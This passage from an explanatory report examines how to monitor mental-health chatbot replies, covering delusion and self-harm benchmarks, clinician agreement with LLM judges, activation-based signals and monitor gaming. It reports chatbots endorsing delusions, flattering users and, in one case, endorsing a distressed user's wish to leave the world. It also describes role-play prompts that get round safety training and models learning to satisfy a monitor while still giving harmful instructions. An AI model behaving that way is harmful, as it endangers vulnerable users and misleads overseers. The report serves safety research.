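| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 32.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 62.3% |

The original logs score so badly on delusions because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot showed that behaviour. In the table, GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of its replies, compared with 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Companies have since released newer models than those in the table.

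Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it had up to 20 messages of context, and in 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages before those. The score covers every reply in the selected stretches, including those well after the mention of suicide, so some of these failures may be reasonable answers to ordinary questions. The longer test could also use only conversations with enough earlier messages, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

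A further analysis adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown each type of behaviour in the conversation. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points less discouragement of harm, 4 points more delusional content and 6 points more talk of a special relationship with the user. This suggests that the chatbot was not simply copying its earlier replies. There was no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

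Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated users instead of analyzing real logs. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. An LLM played each of the 30 resulting users in conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, and another LLM rated how concerning each reply was on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 810 conversations, the ratings rose as the conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations went wrong early, some deteriorated gradually, and in others the chatbot recovered.

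The LLM that played the user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies. The rise therefore shows that persistence often works, but it can't show how often ordinary conversations drift the same way. The chatbots' replies to simulated users with no mental health problem were much less concerning.

### How well clinicians agree about replies

These results depend on an LLM's judgement of each reply, and clinicians might judge the replies differently. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* for VERA-MH, a suicide-safety test developed at Spring Health, the mental health company where they work. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The ratings ranged from best practice to high potential for harm.

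The clinicians agreed fairly well with one another, with an alpha of 0.77. An LLM judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was higher, at 0.81, but this doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some of the individual clinicians' errors. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

The four LLMs tested as judges were weaker on the ratings that matter most, catching between 77% and 85% of those that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm. In more than a quarter of the cases where two clinicians differed, one chose best practice and the other chose high potential for harm.

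Clinicians agreed much less in the audit with simulated users. Their ratings of how concerning a reply was correlated at only 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the LLM judge's. The two studies used different statistics, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the rating methods may explain part of the gap. The VERA-MH clinicians had trained together and filled in a 30-item form. Its specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had offered a crisis line, are easier to agree on than how concerning a reply is.

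Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time, so a monitor that perfectly reproduced one clinician's opinions would still disagree with another on about one reply in four. An operator can reduce this problem by monitoring for specific acts, as Microsoft did, but some serious failures involve no specific act to detect. The LLM judge rated half of the VERA-MH conversations as having high potential for harm because the chatbot had never properly checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

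### Problems that carry over from monitoring users

Disputed labels and rarity are problems for monitors of replies as well as monitors of users. In the WildChat test, the cascade flagged each behaviour in at most 0.2% of replies, or about 20 of the 10,066. If one reply in 2,000 encouraged a user to replace their friends, the sample would contain about five such replies. If the monitor flagged 20 replies, including all five of these, 15 of the 20 flags would still be wrong.

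An operator can get test cases more easily for chatbots than for users, because it can provoke a chatbot into thousands of bad replies but can't do anything similar to people. But provoked replies may differ from the ones that occur naturally, as the Replika results suggest.

Distribution shift may be even worse for replies. People's language changes gradually, but a chatbot's style can change for every user the day its company releases a new model. In the VERA-MH study, the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, and Bentley and colleagues had noticed in practice sessions that longer, more complicated replies were harder to rate consistently. Each group had only 30 conversations, so the true gap could be smaller, but an operator should still recheck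 its monitor with every new model, even if the definitions of bad behaviour haven't changed.

The hardest problem to avoid is that the same reply can help one user and harm another. "Trust your instincts and go for it" is a kind reply to someone who is thinking of taking up pottery, but it could be disastrous for someone who hasn't slept for four days and wants to sell their house. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where a normally supportive kind of reply strengthened the user's particular problem, such as agreement for a person with delusions. To recognise those replies as harmful, a monitor has to infer something about the user's state. The Microsoft approach was meant to avoid that inference, and its eight behaviours do so only because the team chose ones that are visible in a single reply.

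Some tests give an LLM judge very little context. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,160 scenarios based on reported cases of harm. The judge rated 37% of the chatbots' replies as making the situation worse. It had a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, which the researchers left out so that it would assess each reply independently. Such a judge can recognise a reply that praises starvation, but it can't tell that a chatbot has given the same helpline number for the tenth time.

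### What is easier about monitoring replies

A monitor that checks a chatbot's replies has access to all the behaviour it needs to assess. A chatbot can reinforce someone's attachment only through its replies, whereas a suicidal person may write only about their CV. This probably explains why raters of the delusional chat logs agreed much more on whether a chatbot had claimed to be sentient than on whether a user was deluded.

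An operator can also give a past conversation to a new model and compare its reply with the original, though this doesn't show whether a different reply would have helped the person. In December 2025, Anthropic reported doing this with real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly. Claude Opus 4.5 continued them appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. These models are no longer current, but the method works for any model.

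The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive. Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

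Reruns could make a service look safer than it is, however, because they do not exactly reproduce what happened. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies in *DelusionEval*, and the category of delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the originals. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50.3%. Some drop was inevitable, because they had selected conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt will usually be closer to average. The original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the rerun lacked.

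The main advantage of monitoring the AI's replies is that an operator can correct them without intruding on the user. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unedited copy of the conversation, and a small difference of about 0.4 points remained over the next five exchanges, even though only one message had been changed. The researchers suggest that a service could rewrite risky replies before the user sees them.

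If the alarm is false, the user then gets only a slightly stiffer answer, so the operator can act on weak evidence. But the operator still shouldn't block every flagged behaviour. The Microsoft team cites research in which outright suppression hid how often a system was wrong and pushed users to less restrictive services. Someone who enjoys affectionate role-play and knows it is role-play may move to an app with no monitor.

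### Signals inside the model

A monitor can also use an AI's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. There is no equivalent information for a human user. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, and researchers have looked for patterns in them that correspond to a model's character or to emotions.

#### Drift away from the assistant character

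In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three freely available models play 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and prophets. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average activations when the model behaved as it normally does, as an assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a model's position along it measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

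LLMs then played the users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

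A monitor could flag low positions on this axis, but the evidence that they signal danger is indirect. In one experiment, a model took on a role and then received a harmful request, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The further the model was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone was a crude guide, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but the model was more harmful as a demon. Nobody tested whether the position predicts harmful replies to people in distress.

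The position also depends heavily on what the user has just written. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A monitor that flags low positions might therefore detect little more than users talking about their feelings, which a text classifier can detect with less computation.

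The axis may be more useful for correcting a model than for monitoring it. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position and adjusted the activations whenever they fell below it. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis and *τ* is the minimum, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

If *v* has length 1, the term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis. When the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds two units along the axis. When the position is already above 5, nothing changes. The rule cut harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get round safety training by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

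That is promising, but the evidence for emotional conversations comes from a few case studies with simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable at the time. The researchers also don't claim that the corrected replies are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

#### Representations of emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories, each about a character who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a pattern specific to that emotion.

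These patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the pattern for terror became stronger. A signal like this might help detect a suicide plan in a calm message, which an emotion classifier could mistake for good news. The researchers did not test it for that purpose.

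The patterns also affect what the model writes. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely. Claude praised the user's gift when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "loving", and disagreed more bluntly when they weakened it. Warmth and flattery therefore seem to depend partly on the same patterns, which fits Anthropic's explanation for its models' poor results on sycophancy.

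The "loving" pattern would still be a poor alarm, because a monitor that flagged it would mostly flag kindness. The pattern was also active in all twelve everyday situations that the researchers used as a check, from a child's first steps to the death of a dog, where most people would want a kind reply.

The patterns also don't reveal a lasting mood. They track the emotion relevant to the current passage and may change within a sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal of an emotion that persists when it isn't being expressed, but their best candidate responded to ordinary text in ways that made little sense. They also stress that the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

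The model has separate activation patterns for the emotions of the person it is talking to, but these patterns can only reflect information in the user's words. If someone hides their despair and asks for help with a CV, an operator can't detect the despair from the activations.

Outsiders usually can't use these signals, because companies rarely let them record the activations of their leading models. The Microsoft monitors need only the text of the replies, so a regulator or researcher could run them on any chatbot.

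### When a model learns to satisfy the monitor

A chatbot can learn to improve a monitor's scores if its developer uses them in training, whereas users generally don't change their behaviour to do so. Training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, which may not be what the developer intended. If the monitor rewards any mention of a helpline, then when the student who wrote that she wants to die asks how to turn off location sharing, the chatbot might give her full instructions and add a helpline number at the end. If the monitor penalises "I missed you", the chatbot might learn to write "it was quiet here without you" instead.

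OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. In October 2025, it published results from automated tests based on the guides and from clinicians. The automated tests compared the new version of GPT-5 with the previous one, while the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

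| Subject | Fall in bad replies, automated tests | Fall in bad replies, clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% |

The improvement looks larger in the automated tests in all three rows. This could be because the model partly learned to satisfy the guides rather than to help people. But the two columns use different conversations and different older models, so the comparison can't establish that. The clinicians did find a real improvement, and training on good criteria is a sensible way to get one, but the automated score may then stop being independent evidence of it.

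Public tests have a similar weakness. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that developers may tune their models to a fixed set of questions, deliberately or not, until a high score is weak evidence of how the models behave in other conversations. Their simulated users write new messages each time, which makes the test harder to memorise, but a developer could still train a model to get high scores from the judge.

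A developer can keep its measurements reliable by leaving at least one monitor out of training and having clinicians regularly read new conversations that neither the model nor the monitor was trained on. If the training monitor's scores keep improving while the clinicians' ratings stay flat, the model is probably learning to score well on that monitor without behaving better. The same precaution would apply to internal signals, because a model trained to stay at the assistant end of the axis could have the right activations and still give bad advice.
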